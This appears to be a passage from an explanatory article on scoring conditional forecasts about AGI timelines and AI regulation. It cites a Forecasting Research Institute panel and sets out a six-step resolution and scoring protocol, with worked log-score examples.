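A later question from the same panel avoids the confusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel asked for the probability that more than 50% of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this will happen if it does. The first answer is the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the second is a conditional forecast that is void if the panel never agrees.

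The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if agreement comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of agreement by 2039 at 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. If that happened, their log score by the chain rule would be ln(0.8) + ln(0.25) = −1.609. The Forecasting Research Institute's post needs a more consistent definition of AGI. Its main text requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a footnote refers to top human performance.

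### A protocol to fix in advance

Most of these problems are easy to prevent before forecasting starts but nearly impossible to fix afterwards. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the basic principle that everyone should understand which outcomes count, both before and after the event. For the invented country, a ministry could publish the following rules with its probabilities.

1. **List paths that can't overlap, and add "other".** The analyst gave 100% to accelerate, hold and regress, and nothing to a country that passes a testing law and repeals another duty in the same year. If that happened, her log score would be minus infinity. Reserving 2% for "other" and scaling down the rest would cost her only 0.02 whenever one of the named outcomes occurred.

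2. **Say what counts and who decides.** Each milestone and outcome needs a written test, a source and a substitute source. Murphy and colleagues usually name a public source for each measurable question, and at least three experts from outside the panel who will help settle it if that source fails. Outside judges are preferable for a vague scenario, because a panelist who predicted slow progress may be tempted to vote for it.

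3. **Fix three dates.** The ministry needs a deadline for the forecasts, one for the condition and one for the outcome. Under the analyst's milestone, an incident in December 2027 that officials attribute to AI in February 2028 doesn't count. The ministry should score the forecasts made before the deadline separately from later updates, since saying 60% a year before an incident is harder than saying it the next morning.

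4. **Choose the score and the baseline.** The log score suits whole paths, and the ranked probability score suits an ordered outcome. The baseline forecaster should answer the same questions by a simple rule, such as 80% for hold and 10% each for accelerate and regress. This can be hard to beat, because laws often don't change. If there is no incident and the rules hold, the baseline scores −0.223 and the analyst −0.693. A second baseline, her own overall forecast, shows whether the conditions helped.

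5. **Leave void items out of the average, but publish them.** If the condition doesn't occur, the forecast gets no score. Recording it as zero would be a mistake, because zero is a perfect log score. Readers should also see how many forecasts were void, since an average based on 12 of 90 forecasts deserves less trust than one based on 80.

6. **Settle how to treat ambiguous results.** Judges should decide separately and without seeing the forecasts. If three out of five say "hold" and two say "accelerate", the ministry can give the outcomes weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After an incident, the analyst would then score 0.6 × ln(0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.6) = −0.927. Forecasters need to know this beforehand, because under this rule their best answer is the share of judges they expect to choose each outcome. The alternative is to void every split decision, and the ministry has to commit to that beforehand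 too. If a grader quietly voided half of the cases in which the analyst's conditional forecast did worse than her overall one, her average gain would appear to rise from 0.075 to 0.16.
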